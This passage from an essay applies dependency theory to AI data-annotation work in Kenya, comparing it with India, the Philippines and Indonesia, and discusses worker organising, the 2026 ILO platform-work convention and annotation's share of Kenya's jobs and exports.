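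Annotation in Kenya has more in common with the Indonesian case. Foreign companies supply the orders and the tools, and they can withdraw both. Kenya buys few labels, so it has no equivalent of Korea's protected market. No foreign government has offered to finance a Kenyan AI industry on a comparable scale.

The weakness of Kvangraven's version is that it's hard to refute. The constraints explain why a poor country stays poor, and if it grows rich, they can be said to have been weaker there. Her account of Korea is plausible, but she could fit it to facts that were already known. The theory is more useful if it makes predictions, and for annotation it would predict that vendors in countries without their own AI companies will stay in routine work even as their exports grow. Madagascar fits so far, but a few large Kenyan or Malagasy firms selling their own AI products abroad would be good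 evidence against the theory.

### Moving up

India is the strongest example of a country escaping dependence. Its programmers began with routine work for foreign clients, and Indian-owned companies such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services grew into some of the largest technology employers in the world. In Cardoso and Faletto's terms, India built a locally controlled export industry. These companies still sell mostly to foreigners, but they have many clients and their own managers and capital, so losing one contract rarely threatens them.

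The Philippines grew mainly through call centres, many of them foreign-owned, and some of its companies now invest abroad. Arends reports that ADEC Innovations, an outsourcing company headquartered in the Philippines, has pledged $10 million to Kenya for 2,000 outsourcing jobs. This is a sign of progress for the Philippines, but it might only put another company between Kenyan workers and the final client.

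This chain resembles the ones Frank described. Suppose an American developer pays a Philippine company $8 an hour for labels, and the company pays $3 to workers in Nairobi. Part of the surplus that once went to San Francisco now goes to Manila. Kenya is no better off, and its workers are one step further from the people who decide how much work there will be.

Kenya also has less time than India had, because models can now do much of the routine labelling that a new firm would start with. Workers' individual experience is a poor substitute for a company with its own assets. Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan with eight years in data labelling, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers don't value his skills and that he couldn't predict whether he would still have a job in a month or two.

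One success in Kvangraven's account of Indonesia suggests another route. The country moved from exporting logs to exporting plywood, helped by government support and by having the world's second largest supply of timber when other sources were running out. The closest thing annotators have to scarce timber is African languages. A Kenyan company that owned good collections of Swahili speech could license them to several developers instead of selling labellers' hours, provided developers cared enough about Swahili to pay.

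### Organising across borders

Annotators could also try to improve their position together. The Data Labelers Association has 1,100 members and says it met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. Its campaign has had some effect, as CloudFactory, a vendor active in Kenya, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects, according to WageIndicator. Workers had so little security before that even these short contracts are an improvement.

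American workers who trained Google's AI through Appen organised with the Alphabet Workers Union, and their pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, Google ended its contract with Appen. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and there is no proof that the 45% rise was the reason. But other workers could reasonably fear that they would lose their jobs if a campaign succeeded, and that fear alone makes organising harder.

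A union confined to Nairobi has little power over a client that can send the work to Manila. A union that organised Meta's annotators in Nairobi, Dublin and Manila together would have more power, because Meta would have fewer other places to send the work. But people in those cities compete for some of the same work, and those in the poorest places may prefer to take a contract that others have refused.

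Clients are vulnerable too. Footage from Meta's glasses led to an inquiry by Britain's privacy regulator, an investigation in Kenya and a class action in the United States, according to WeeTracker. A few workers who disclosed information about customers' privacy probably caused Meta more trouble than a strike at Sama would have. But they and their colleagues may have lost their jobs because of the disclosures, so workers can't use this power often.

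### The new treaty on platform work

An international rule could stop countries from undercutting one another. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN labour agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). The convention sets binding standards on pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm and the correct classification of workers.

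The Convention applies to self-employed people as well as employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026), and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) lists data work among the activities the Convention addresses. This could matter a great deal to annotators on platforms such as Remotasks, whom labour laws often don't cover because they are classed as independent contractors.

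However, the Convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) notes that governments must now decide whether to ratify it and put it into local law. If only Kenya did so, a platform could recruit elsewhere. The rules would work better if most host countries, or the countries where platforms are headquartered, adopted them. The United States, home to most of the vendors Silva found, has ratified very few ILO conventions.

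The 1,108 people who lost their jobs at Sama would probably have gained little from the Convention, because they worked for an outsourcing firm with an office, which most people wouldn't call a platform. Better standards can raise annotators' pay and give them some protection when work disappears, but developers would still decide how much work to send and whether to renew a contract.

### A workforce, a sector and an economy

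Whether the arrangement is dependent has a different answer for the workers, the industry and the country.

Many annotators are dependent in the everyday sense. They have few other ways to earn as much, and people they will never meet decide whether they have work the next day. Nine in ten people in WageIndicator's survey were worried about their future, though Sama was dismissing people at the time. This dependence has limits, since former employees in the Sama trial were still earning well compared with others some time after they had left.

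Kenya's annotation sector meets Dos Santos's definition almost completely. It has very few local customers, so it can grow only when foreign developers want more labels, and it shrinks when they want fewer. India's sector is less exposed because its companies also sell many other services.

The industry's shares of jobs and exports are a good first indication of whether a whole economy depends on annotation. No reliable count of Kenya's annotators exists, so the table uses two guesses. The lower is 30,000, the number of people the Data Labelers Association says it trained, and the other is more than three times as high. Kenya has roughly 20 million people in work and exports of around $12 billion a year. The table assumes that each annotator brings in $6,000 a year, about twice Sama's minimum salary.

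| | Share of jobs | Share of exports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kenya, if it has 30,000 annotators | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Kenya, if it has 100,000 annotators | 0.5% | 5% |
| Venezuelan oil in Baran's time | 2% | over 90% |

Jobs alone are a poor measure of how much a country depends on an industry. In Venezuela, oil employed only one worker in fifty, but it earned nearly all of the country's foreign currency and much of the government's revenue, so a decision in New York or London could upset the whole economy. Even on the higher guess, annotation matters far less to Kenya's economy than oil did to Venezuela's. If every foreign client left, tens of thousands of families would suffer badly, but Kenya could still pay for most of its imports. Similarly, Madagascar's computing services, of which annotation was only a part, made up about 2% of its exports in 2018.

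Kenya may still be a dependent economy for other reasons, such as its foreign debts or its need to import technology. Annotation would then be one result of its dependence rather than a cause of it. The Philippines is more exposed to decisions made abroad, because outsourcing as a whole employs well over a million people there and brings in a large part of its export earnings. If American companies replaced most of their call-centre staff with AI, the effects would reach far beyond the industry. The Philippines is also much richer than Kenya, partly because of outsourcing.
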